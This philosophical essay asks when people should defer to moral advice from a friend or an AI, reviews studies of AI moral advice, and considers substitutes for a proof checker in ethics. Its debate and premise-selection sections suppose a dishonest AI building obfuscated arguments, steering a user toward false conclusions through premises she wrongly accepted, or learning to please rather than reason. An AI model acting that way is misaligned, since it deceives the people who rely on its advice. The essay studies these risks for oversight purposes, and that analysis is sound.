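
Another objection is that people cannot tell whom to believe. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's prediction by looking out of the window the next day, without knowing any meteorology. McGrath argues that people cannot check moral claims in a similar way because they lack independent access to the moral facts. Eleanor could ask her friend a hundred moral questions, but she would have to use her own moral judgment to mark the answers.

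Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that even if moral experts exist, the people who need them cannot identify them. Experts don't need anyone else's moral expertise, and non-experts know too little to tell whether a supposed expert's advice about a complex situation is correct.

One of Sliwa's two replies to McGrath is that Eleanor has no independent check on her own judgment either, so the lack of a check on her friend's is no reason to prefer her own. That is true, but it does not give her a reason to prefer her friend's judgment. If she cannot compare the two, she may have to leave the question open.

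Sliwa's other reply is that mathematics is in the same position. Nobody has independent access to mathematical facts, and we can assess a mathematician only by mathematical reasoning, our own or that of people we trust. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testimony always requires an independent check. But a proof is much easier to check than to find, and a proof checker's kernel can check one that nobody could read. Eleanor can follow her friend's whole argument and still not know whether its premises are true, although ethics may have partial substitutes for a proof checker.

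Howell points out that Eleanor can recognize a moral expert without being an expert on everything herself. She might be a good judge of fairness, notice over the years that her friend is too, and then trust her friend about animals. This works only if skill at one kind of moral question carries over to another. In Sliwa's less ambitious example, Anna cares about being polite but cannot always tell whether her emails sound rude, so she asks a friend who is better at this. Anna already knows what rudeness is and thinks it is bad, so she relies on her friend only to spot it.

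Cholbi's dilemma is much less serious in cases like Anna's. It is most serious when the adviser's answer depends on a value the person receiving the advice does not share, because then the advice will look mistaken to her whether or not it is.

### Why optimists defend deference

Optimists often start from everyday cases in which refusing to defer would be worse. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism and can recognize flagrant examples of it, but often cannot see why the women he lives with call some men sexist. Jones thinks he should believe them anyway.

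Sliwa adds the case of Tom and Sara, who are planning a wedding. They wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more. They know that Tom's parents would be happy to, so they are unsure only about fairness. Because they would save money if the answer were yes, they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. If they then reconsidered the question themselves, they might talk themselves out of a good answer.

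Sliwa thinks moral deference seems troubling only when something else is wrong. Sometimes the person is ignorant of something obvious, like the man who has to ask a friend about the drowning child. Sometimes the person has bad motives, like a woman who asks her mother for advice so that she can blame her mother later. And sometimes the question is controversial, which Sliwa thinks is Eleanor's problem. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so if Eleanor had asked a different reliable friend, she might have come away with the opposite belief. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the question by picking one expert.

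So although Sliwa is an optimist, she agrees with the pessimists that Eleanor should not simply believe her friend. The same reasoning would apply to an AI's verdict about farmed fish. Sliwa's defence applies much better to the cases of Peter and the wedding than to the surprising moral conclusions that people might hope to get from an AI.

Lewis (2020) argues that explanations of this kind, even taken together, do not account for every troubling case. Howell's amnesia example concerns abortion, one of the most controversial moral questions, so it doesn't clearly show that Sliwa's explanation fails, even though the amnesiac defers only to himself. A better test would be an uncontroversial claim that an intelligent person could easily miss, and it isn't obvious that deferring on such a claim would seem odd.

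Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, takes a different approach, starting from the risk of doing wrong:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimize the risk that they will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes a person has good reason to think that somebody else's moral judgment is more reliable than her own.
3. In such cases she reduces the risk of acting wrongly by following that person's judgment.
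4. So, other things being equal, she ought to defer.

Suppose Eleanor would be right about questions like this six times in ten and her friend eight times in ten. If she goes by her own judgment, she doubles her chance of acting wrongly, from 20% to 40%. She may gain some practice in moral thinking, but the animals suffer if she is wrong. Enoch therefore argues in *Moral Deference* that deferring can be admirable and sometimes even morally required.

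Enoch's argument seems to be a good answer to Hills and Howell, whose objections mostly concern the person who defers. Eleanor's moral development matters, but it would be strange to put it ahead of everyone her decisions affect. Enoch's argument is a much weaker reply to Cholbi, who denies that Eleanor could have good reason to accept premise 2. The argument also concerns what she should do, and she could stop eating meat to be on the safe side without believing that eating meat is wrong.

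Enoch does think there is something fishy about moral deference, and he explains it by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments. People feel these emotions about particular things, such as a pig's pain, and hardly at all about the bare fact that something is wrong. He adds that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in morality, not just deference. An AI's unexplained verdict would be opaque evidence. If Enoch is right, people should expect to feel uneasy about it even when the AI is reliable, so their unease is only weak evidence against the verdict.

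### When the friend is an AI

Suppose Eleanor asks an AI, and it tells her that eating meat is wrong. Some of the worries about taking her friend's word are more serious in this case.

Her friend presumably meant what she said, and Eleanor could ask her to answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. Probably nobody at the company that made the AI would accept responsibility for the claim that eating meat is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady may be right that the AI's output is not testimony. But a thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature even though a thermometer can't take responsibility for it. If the AI were known to be reliable about ethics, its verdicts would be evidence too. The lack of a responsible speaker matters mainly because nobody knows that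 the AI is reliable, and a speaker with something to lose would give Eleanor some reason to trust the claim.

The AI may also not grasp moral concepts well. Sliwa thinks that people learn to recognize unfairness partly through experience, and that someone who grew up with many siblings may be better at it than an only child. An AI lacks that experience, though it has learned from many people's descriptions of it. Sliwa also compares moral skill to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing many of them, and this is fairly encouraging for an AI. But other tests eventually show a doctor whether the patient was ill, and there may be no similar check on moral judgments.

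Cholbi thinks that a moral expert cannot be indifferent to her own moral advice. Eleanor might be more inclined to believe her friend after seeing her give up bacon. An AI gives up nothing when it advises against eating meat, so it can't give Eleanor this reason to believe it.

Finally, Tom and Sara asked their friend because she had no stake in the answer. An AI has no stake in who pays for a wedding either, so on many private questions it may be less biased than a relative. It is harder to say whether an AI is unbiased about eating meat, because the company that trained it wants people to keep using it, and most of its customers probably eat meat. A verdict against eating meat would not flatter those customers, which is some reason to take it more seriously than a verdict in favor of it.

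Eleanor can test an AI's consistency far more than a friend's, which reduces one worry about deference a good deal. Her friend would lose patience after twenty questions, but she can ask the AI thousands, checking whether its answer stays the same when she rewords the question or swaps the people in a story. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, discussed below, mentions an earlier finding that a chatbot recommended one side of a moral dilemma about as often as the other. Eleanor could discover that with a few minutes of repeated questions.

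Consistent answers would give Eleanor only limited reason to trust the AI about meat, however. Suppose she asks it about a thousand cases in which she is sure of the answer, such as torturing someone for fun, and it agrees with her every time. Two AIs that disagree about whether eating meat is wrong could both pass this test. Howell notes that Kantians and consequentialists disagree in tricky cases but agree that torture for fun is wrong. The easy questions rule out many bad advisers, but Eleanor cannot use them to work out which of the remaining ones is right about meat.

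### Ratings of AI moral advice

In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's (cited in Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, 2026).

Knowledge at Wharton reports a study of ethical advice, run in 2023 and 2025, that compared three groups. In the first group, 72% said they would not prefer an AI's response. The figure was 53% in the second group, which saw a human answer and an AI answer with the sources disclosed, and 46% in the third, which did not know which answer came from the AI. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, thinks people stop being averse to AI advice when they see how good it is.

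These studies show that people think the advice is good, but they don't establish that it is. When patients prefer a charming doctor, researchers can check whether that doctor's patients recover, but nobody has a similar way to check whether the AI's advice was morally correct. The people rating the advice are also the non-experts in Cholbi's dilemma. If they could reliably tell which answer to a hard question was correct, they would have little need for an adviser. If they can't, their ratings may mostly reflect how well the advice is written or how closely it matches what they already thought. The ratings do count for something on ordinary questions, where people are fairly good judges, because an adviser whom most people considered callous or silly about everyday problems would be a poor choice for difficult ones.

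### Do people defer to it?

Landes and colleagues examined whether people who change their minds after reading an AI's moral advice are deferring to it or judging its reasons for themselves. Their three studies used everyday dilemmas in which someone must choose between their own interests and another person's.

In the first study, everyone read advice written by an AI, but some participants believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposedly human advisers as more trustworthy, but the advice changed people's minds equally whichever label it carried.

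In the second, participants talked to a real language model. For some of them, the researchers had altered it to give inappropriate, rambling advice at first. This made no difference to how persuasive its later advice on the dilemmas was.

In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it seems good enough, and find this worrying.

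The second result is the most troubling for anyone who hopes people will trust AI advisers only after testing them. An adviser's record is the main thing that could justify trusting it without hearing its reasons, and these participants saw a bad record and ignored it. The dilemmas were minor, though, and people may take more care over important decisions. A recommendation without reasons might also lead someone to think of her own, and then she would not be deferring in Howell's sense.

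*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found something similar with a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced people whether or not an argument came with it. One suggested explanation is that people find moral dilemmas burdensome and take any advice that relieves them of the burden. In the experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, however, reasons did make a difference. So in two of the three papers, a verdict without reasons did about as well as one with them. The papers used different dilemmas and procedures, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

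Landes and colleagues think that people should judge an AI's reasons instead of deferring to it. They hold that language models produce whatever text is statistically likely, whether or not it is true, but that this doesn't matter if the reader judges the reasons herself. This is sensible advice when she can assess the reasons. But it means forgoing an AI's help in the cases where it would be most useful, when it has noticed something important that she can't follow. And an argument produced without regard to truth can still mislead a reader who finds it clear.

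*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a less demanding view, though not specifically about ethics. It argues that when an AI system is more accurate than human experts, people should weigh its verdict with everything else they know rather than let it replace their own judgment. Sliwa says much the same about human testimony. If a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should also consider what she knows about cyanide.

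Eleanor could treat the AI's verdict in this way. If it has handled many other kinds of questions well and gives the same answer however she asks, she should probably become somewhat more confident that eating meat is wrong. But she knows that thoughtful people disagree and that she has no good way to tell whether the AI is better placed to judge than they are. Its verdict may be little more than a reason to think about the question herself, which she avoided at the start.

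## Checkability in ethics: the missing proof checker and its possible substitutes

Someone wondering whether eating meat is wrong has no good way to tell whether an AI can judge the question better than her friends can. Mathematicians rarely have this problem with a formal proof, because a proof assistant's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. Nobody has built a comparable checker for ethics. But proof assistants can already check whether the conclusion of a formalized moral argument follows from its premises, and philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several ways to check the rest.

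Mathematicians trust a proof assistant's verdict because nobody can adjust the rules to suit a proof, nearly everyone accepts the axioms, anyone can run the check, and the result does not depend on the author's honesty. They can also usually agree about what the formal statement means. Anyone can also run Isabelle or Lean on a formal moral argument, and neither program will accept an invalid step because of the author's moral reputation. Fixed rules, shared axioms and agreement about what the statement means are harder to achieve in ethics.

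### Reasoning about duties in a proof assistant

The logic built into proof assistants has symbols for "and", "not" and "every", but none for "ought". Philosophers have invented deontic logics, which are systems of rules for reasoning about obligation, but the simplest of these goes wrong on quite ordinary rules. Take an example based on European data protection law:

1. Companies ought to process personal data lawfully.
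2. It ought to be the case that if a company processes data lawfully, it does not erase the data.
3. If a company has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase the data.
4. This company has processed some data unlawfully.

In the simplest deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 imply that the company ought not to erase the data, and lines 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. That logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so the four lines are inconsistent, and any statement follows from them, including that the company ought to burn down its offices. Nothing is wrong with the rules, so the fault must lie in the logic.

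*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework for trying out different logics. Its bottom layer contains a logic of obligation, its middle layer a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and its top layer examples and applications. Isabelle's own logic stays the same, and users define words like "ought" and "necessarily" inside it by stating in which possible situations a sentence containing them is true. For example, "necessarily p" becomes "p is true in every situation that is possible from here". Isabelle can then check an argument about duties in the same way as a proof about numbers.

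Benzmüller and colleagues want software of this kind to vet an AI system's proposed actions before the system takes them. They say it does not matter for this purpose how the AI arrived at its proposal. Similarly, it does not matter how Claude arrived at a proof that it writes for Lean to check.

If an example gives an absurd result, LogiKEy's users may go back and change the theory, or even the logic, whereas a mathematician whose proof fails cannot change Lean's rules. This flexibility makes sense for research, but someone who wanted a particular moral conclusion could keep adjusting the rules for "ought" until the conclusion followed. So a reader of a checked moral argument has to judge the logic as well as the premises.

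### Gewirth's argument, line by line

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from claims that anyone who acts at all must accept. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is roughly that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. If the argument works, an egoist who denies that other people have this right contradicts himself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote the argument out in Isabelle. In words, their version goes like this:

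1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessarily good from my point of view.
5. If something is necessarily good from my point of view and is possible, it ought to come about. So I ought to have freedom and well-being.
6. If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
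7. Somebody interferes with my having them exactly when it is impossible for me to have them. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes.
8. To have a right to something just is for there to be an obligation on others not to interfere with it. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
9. Nothing in lines 1 to 8 depended on who I am, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle can verify the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that Gewirth's argument had left out the general premises in lines 5 and 7, and they had to amend the principle that "ought" implies "can" to get line 6. They then used a program to find a situation in which all the premises are true, so the premises do not contradict each other. That situation contained only one person, though, which makes it an odd test of a theory about how people should treat one another.

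Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did not set out to defend Gewirth, and they describe the problems they fixed as minor. But the premises they had to add include some of the most doubtful in the argument. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1981 that needing something is different from having a right to it, and Gewirth's defenders have long argued about whether MacIntyre missed the point. Readers who share MacIntyre's worry can see from the formal version that they should examine line 5 closely, though the formal version doesn't settle the dispute.

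Line 7 is stranger because, taken literally, it implies that if an incurable illness makes it impossible for a woman to have well-being, somebody must be interfering with her. Somebody could presumably repair this by redefining interference and checking whether the proof still holds. Isabelle would never have detected the problem, because line 7 is a premise and the steps that use it are valid.

### A contradiction that nobody noticed

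Checkers have found flaws in arguments that people had studied for decades. Around 1970 Kurt Gödel wrote down a short argument for the existence of God. It is partly about value, because it concerns properties he called "positive" in a moral and aesthetic sense. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody noticed that the argument's axioms were inconsistent until 2013, when the automatic theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction.

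Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the problem to Gödel's definition of an essence. The contradiction can be reconstructed as follows:

1. On Gödel's definition, a property is an essence of a thing if it entails every property the thing has. One property entails another if, necessarily, whatever has the first has the second.
2. Nothing could possibly have the property of not being identical to itself. So there could never be a thing that has it and lacks some other property, which means that it entails every property. It is therefore an essence of everything.
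3. A thing necessarily exists, in Gödel's sense, if for each of its essences there must be something that has it.
4. Gödel's axioms count necessary existence as a positive property, and imply that any positive property could belong to something. So there could be something that necessarily exists.
5. If there were, then by lines 2 and 3 there would have to be something that is not identical to itself, which is impossible.

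The logician Dana Scott had avoided this inconsistency when he transcribed Gödel's notes, by adding the requirement that a thing must have its own essence. Leo-II found the strange property in line 2 by blind guessing, and people then took a long time to understand and verify its refutation.

Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened otherwise. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out this unwelcome consequence, and theorem provers later confirmed it. Several philosophers have weakened the axioms to avoid it. A prover can confirm that the new axioms have the intended consequences, but people still have to decide which axioms to believe.

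A proof checker can show someone who dislikes a conclusion which assumptions it needs. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) translated 30 files of these arguments from Isabelle into Lean and used Lean to list the postulates behind each theorem. He also turned the steps of the arguments into 294 test problems for automatic provers, which together solved 232 within a minute each.

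A proof assistant can also confirm that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. If somebody constructs a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, the kernel can check that both are so. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) applies this method to the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*, which is about metaphysics.

### A theorem that was false as stated

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is closer to ethics. Suppose three people rank three options, one as ABC, another as BCA and the third as CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow asked whether any other method of combining people's rankings into one for society would do better. He required, among other things, that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and that nobody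 should be a dictator whose preferences always win. In 1950 he announced that no method could meet all his conditions if there were at least three options that people were free to rank in any way.

Julian Blau showed in 1957 that Arrow's original theorem was false. Eichinger (2009), in slides on *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, sets out Blau's counterexample, which has at least three people, one of them called Glutton, and four options, a, b, c and d. People may rank a, b and c in any order, but each person must put d either above all three or below all three. If Glutton puts d at the top, everyone else must put it at the bottom, and vice versa. Society copies Glutton's ranking of a, b and c, but puts d where everyone else does. Glutton is not a dictator, because society never follows his placement of d. The method also meets all of Arrow's other conditions, so it contradicts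 his original theorem.

Arrow could fix the theorem by requiring a method to work for every possible combination of rankings. Murakami's *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function* (1961) accepts Blau's criticism but objects that Blau's revision needed far stronger assumptions than Arrow's. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) points out that Arrow wrote his proof largely in words rather than formulas. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) mentions two other published claims in the field that were later refuted by counterexamples. Others have since checked proofs of Arrow's theorem in the proof assistants Isabelle and Mizar.

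A proof assistant would have rejected Arrow's original proof. But checking the corrected theorem has not made people agree about what follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), some have concluded that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while others think it is unreasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions at once.

### What is missing

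Economists often call Arrow's conditions axioms, but Arrow regarded them as value judgments and accepted that a good method need not always satisfy them all. Hardly anyone takes this view of the axioms of arithmetic. Ethics in general is in a worse position. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that no consensus is in sight on which basic moral principles a machine should follow, and that there may never be one.

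The other gap is between formal statements and what people mean by them. Benzmüller used software to compare 548 statements in the Isabelle and Lean versions of Gödel's argument, and all of them matched. No software could compare either version with what Gödel meant by "positive". Mathematicians can test a definition by deriving well-known results from it. Testing a definition of "wrong" against easy cases such as torture for fun would not settle what the word means, just as those cases don't settle which adviser to trust about eating meat.

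A moral argument that passes a proof assistant may still have a false premise, or premises that don't mean what they seem to mean. The six substitutes below might help people catch such errors.

### Checking against what a person already believes

Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, involves adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit together. An AI could be very good at this, since it could collect thousands of a person's moral judgments, look for principles that account for them, and point out where the judgments clash. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun have built a formal model that scores a set of principles and judgments on how well the principles account for the judgments, how systematic the principles are, and how faithful the result is to what the person started with, but someone has to choose how much weight each criterion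 gets.

Coherence is a good test for mistakes like Gödel's, since a contradiction means that at least one claim is false. It is much worse at catching false beliefs that fit together. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who starts out convinced that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He might adjust his other beliefs to fit this one, and would then be in reflective equilibrium. The method is also somewhat circular, because he tests his judgments and principles against each other. It would be more convincing if people with very different starting points reached the same conclusions, but they might not.

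Alternatively, the AI could offer the woman a formal proof that uses only premises she already accepts. This seems to be the closest thing to a kernel that ethics has. The kernel checks every step, so she only has to read the premises and the conclusion. The proof isn't circular as long as the conclusion isn't hidden in one of the premises. Gewirth wanted an argument of this kind with premises that every agent has to accept, and line 5 of his argument shows how hard such premises are to find.

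The danger is that the AI chooses the premises. Suppose it asks the woman about 10,000 plausible moral sentences, and she is right about 99% of them. She has still agreed to 100 false ones. An AI trying to prove something false could look for a proof that relies on one of those. It might do this without bad intentions, if its developers had rewarded it for finding surprising conclusions that people can't refute. She could protect herself by reconsidering each premise the proof uses, preferably before she sees the conclusion.

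### Checking against the past and the future

People can test a forecasting method on old data, and perhaps they could test moral reasoning in the same way. Suppose researchers trained an AI only on texts written before 1750, when slavery was legal in most of the world. If it concluded that slavery was wrong, this would be some evidence that it could find moral truths that most people of the time had missed. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2024, when they assembled nine centuries of text and a set of language models for different periods to test whether AI systems can follow and predict changes in people's values.

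It would be hard to get much evidence by testing whether an AI can reach past moral advances on its own. A few people had already condemned slavery by 1750, so the AI might only be repeating them. There are also very few moral changes that nearly everyone now regards as progress, whereas an AI can attempt thousands of theorems. An AI could pass every test by learning a crude rule, such as "extend moral concern to more beings". That rule gives the right answer on slavery and votes for women, but it might also lead the AI to condemn people for harvesting vegetables.

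The test is also partly circular, because people today decide which changes count as progress. Many educated reformers in 1910 thought eugenics was a great moral advance. If they had designed the test, it would have rewarded an AI for recommending eugenics. People now are surely right about slavery, but if they are making a mistake as bad as eugenics, this test would favour an AI that makes the same mistake.

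Another suggestion is for the AI to predict what a person would believe after thinking about the question for a very long time, with all the relevant facts and arguments. Some philosophers think this is close to what it means for a moral claim to be true. If so, a good enough prediction would answer the moral question. Others think it would only be strong evidence for the answer.

Nobody can wait a century to see whether the prediction is right, but researchers could test shorter ones. The AI might write down what Eleanor will think about eating meat after a month of reading both sides, seal the prediction, and open it at the end of the month. If it predicted correctly for thousands of people, one could have some confidence in its predictions for a year. But this would not show that it could predict the result of a century's reflection. People can also reflect for a long time and still be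 wrong, as when Voevodsky went on believing his mistaken theorem for 15 years.

The method becomes circular if the AI influences the reflection, because an AI that chooses what Eleanor reads can make its prediction come true. Even without bad intentions, it might mistake a temporary change in her opinion for a settled view. In the experiments on AI persuasion described earlier, much of the change in people's opinions had disappeared some months later.

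### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They reasoned that a judge who could never find the flaw in a long argument may recognize it when an opponent points it out. If one AI presented Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, the other could produce Heawood's map, and the judge would only have to look at it. If the dispute were about a longer step, the AIs could break it into smaller ones until they reached something the judge could decide.

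There is some evidence that debate helps. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who judged debates about a story they had not read answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without that help. But these questions had definite answers, which the researchers knew.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with debate in 2020. A dishonest AI can make an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither side can find the false one. The AI's opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to tell the judge which step is at fault. The judge can't simply reject every long and complicated argument, because some are correct.

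Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability of each. The first AI then picks a claim whose estimate it disputes, and they repeat the process with that claim. The second AI only has to give estimates that its opponent cannot show to be mistaken, so it never has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that an honest AI can win under these rules without far more computing power than its opponent, as long as the argument does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities.

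This condition might fail for many moral arguments, since a long chain of considerations could be very finely balanced. A more basic difficulty is that breaking a moral dispute into smaller parts may not lead to a step the judge can check, as it does with a proof. In the argument about farmed fish, the two AIs may reach the claim that it is wrong to cause severe pain for a minor pleasure. If the judge had no idea whether to believe this before the debate, she still has no definite way to decide. She might side with whichever AI argues better or rely on the moral views she already had. If she relies on her own views, debate gives her little more than she could get from the kernel and her own premises. It could still help her a great deal with the facts about fish and with considerations she had overlooked.

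### A good record elsewhere

Finally, people could trust an AI about ethics because it has done well in subjects where they can check its answers. Such records are becoming impressive, and not only through the well-known results in mathematics. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on optimization theory and several areas of physical science without giving them any ideas. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked. But they estimate that a full review would take them months, and they warn that an AI can do remarkable work on one problem and fail on another.

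This substitute is not circular, because nobody needs moral beliefs to see that a proof is correct. But ability in mathematics may not carry over to ethics. Gödel was among the greatest logicians who ever lived, yet the axioms he wrote down when he turned to theology contradicted each other. This is a particular worry with AI because developers can reward an AI prover whenever a proof checker accepts its work, but in ethics they have to rely on people's opinions of its answers. The AI may therefore have learned to reason carefully in mathematics and to please people in ethics.

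An AI's record in mathematics is a good reason to trust its deductions from moral premises, but it gives little support to its judgment of the premises themselves. Someone worried about the factual premises would learn more from a record of accurate predictions about policy outcomes or animal biology.

The table sets out how the six substitutes compare.

| Substitute | What it checks | How a falsehood could pass | Is it circular? |
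|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Whether a person's principles and judgments fit together | Her beliefs are false but fit together | Largely, since her judgments and principles are tests of each other |
| Derivation from accepted premises | Whether a conclusion follows from what she believes | She has agreed to a false premise, or one that goes further than she realized | No, unless a premise contains the conclusion |
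| Recovering past moral progress | Whether an AI can reach later moral views from earlier texts | The AI has learned a crude rule that fits the few known cases | Partly, since people today decide what was progress |
| Predicted reflection | Whether an AI can foresee what she will come to think | She would still be wrong after reflecting | Only if the AI influences her reflection |
| Debate | Whether an opponent can show a judge a flaw | Neither side can find the flaw, or the judge shares the mistake | Partly, since the judge's moral views may decide the outcome |
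| Record in mathematics | Whether an AI is right where people can check | Its ability does not carry over to ethics | No |

### Testing the substitutes

Someone choosing between these methods would want to know how often each leads to true moral beliefs. The corresponding question about a proof checker has a good answer, because its rules derive only truths from truths. If the axioms are true and the program works, any theorem it accepts is true.

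The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for many years that philosophy has nothing like a proof checker. People have some idea of what mathematicians are doing when they prove theorems, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of what philosophers are doing when they make progress. In a 2019 essay he considered several possibilities, including that philosophy is an interminable debate in which another argument may always overturn the last one. If this is right, an AI's moral conclusion could withstand every objection so far and still be refuted by the next. Dai thinks that without a better theory it will be hard to build an AI that does philosophy well, or to tell whether one does.

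The lack of a proof checker for ethics need not rule out moral progress. People were good at mathematics long before anyone had a theory of proof, and they have made moral progress without a theory of that either. But Greek mathematicians could check each other's proofs, and it has never been as easy to check moral arguments.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar difficulty in a 2025 essay about whether AI can safely take over AI safety research. He thinks that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than research that experiments or formal proofs can test. He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. In ethics, people who cannot tell whether a moral conclusion is true might still be able to find out whether the AI that reached it reasons honestly and carefully. For example, they could give it moral arguments with a hidden flaw,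 such as an invalid step or a false claim about fish, and see whether it reports the flaw even when it has previously endorsed the conclusion.

An AI that did well on thousands of these tests would deserve more trust than one that didn't. But the people who set the tests would have to know where the flaws were. They could know this for invalid steps, false facts, and a few moral premises that are obviously false. To test the AI on disputed premises, such as those about how much a fish's pain matters, they would first have to decide for themselves which answers were wrong.

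## Validity: when a correct argument ends in a conclusion people reject

Suppose a proof assistant has accepted every step of an AI's moral argument, and a reader finds all the premises plausible but the conclusion absurd. The argument is valid, but it is sound only if its premises are also true. The reader can accept the conclusion or decide that one of the premises must be false. The second option is a modus tollens response, named after the rule that if p implies q and q is false, then p is false.

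### Implication and inference

In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) distinguished implication, a relation between claims, from inference, in which a person changes her beliefs. If p is true and p implies q, then q is true. But someone who believes p and that p implies q need not go on to believe q. If q is absurd given everything else she believes, she may do better to stop believing p.

Harman thinks people sometimes don't have to choose. Someone who finds that her beliefs contradict each other may not have time to work out which to give up, and removing the contradiction might mean giving up too many other beliefs. She can then live with the contradiction and try not to let it affect the rest of her reasoning. Harman recommends this to most ordinary people who meet a paradoxical argument.

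So a woman who rejects the AI's conclusion has not made a mistake in logic. She may have made some other mistake, depending on how good her reasons are for the premises and against the conclusion.

### Making two balls out of one

Mathematicians face the same choice when a theorem seems absurd. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved that one can divide a solid ball into a finite number of pieces, move the pieces around without stretching them, and end up with two balls, each as big as the first. Five pieces are enough. The main idea works on the ball's surface:

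1. Take a rotation L and its reverse R, and a rotation U about another axis and its reverse D. Choose the angles so that no sequence of these rotations cancels out unless some rotation stands next to its reverse. List every sequence in which none does, writing the latest rotation first.
2. Take the sequences that begin with L and put R in front of each. The R cancels the L, which leaves every sequence that does not begin with R.
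3. Add the sequences that begin with R, and the list is complete. The sequences that begin with U and D make a second complete list in the same way.
4. Sort the points of the surface into families, with two points in the same family if some sequence takes one to the other. Choose a starting point in each family. Apart from some exceptions that need separate treatment, exactly one sequence leads from the starting point to each point in the family. So the four groups of sequences correspond to four sets of points, and rotating two of these sets gives two complete surfaces.

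Step 4 requires choosing a point from each of infinitely many families, with no rule for which point to choose. The axiom of choice, one of the three standard axioms in Lean, guarantees that such a selection exists. The resulting sets are so scattered that they cannot be assigned a volume, which is why the volumes need not add up.

Some people respond by doubting the axiom of choice. When Felix Hausdorff published an earlier paradox of this kind in 1914, Émile Borel blamed the axiom. Most mathematicians instead gave up the belief that every part of a ball has a volume. Chow notes in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that most mathematicians, if pressed, would name a system that includes the axiom as the accepted basis of mathematics.

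The belief was fairly easy to give up, because nobody can cut an orange into pieces like these and many useful theorems depend on the axiom. The doubters also don't have to dispute the proof, since both sides agree that the ball can be doubled if the axiom is true.

### A contradiction in arithmetic

If Tymoczko's supercomputer produced an unreadable proof that the axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, mathematicians could not simply accept the contradiction. They would have to reject either the computer's report or one of the axioms.

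Something similar nearly happened in 2011. Chow recounts that Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician, announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic, and even a small, apparently safe part of them, were inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error. In a reply quoted in The Big Questions' *Big News* (2011), Nelson thanked his correspondent for spotting the error and ended with "I withdraw my claim." He still regarded the consistency of arithmetic as an open problem.

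Nelson's readers didn't have to choose because they could find the bad step, but nobody could look for one in the supercomputer's proof. If it were a formal proof, people could run several checkers on it, and they would be right to suspect a bug first. Set theory proves that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent by showing that the ordinary whole numbers satisfy them all, so a genuine contradiction in those axioms would discredit set theory too.

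If every checker accepted the proof, mathematicians would have to decide which axiom to give up. Most of the axioms express very simple facts about numbers, so the obvious one to doubt is induction. This is the axiom that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. People could restrict induction to simpler properties and check whether the proof still worked. They could then learn something about the source of the problem without following the proof.

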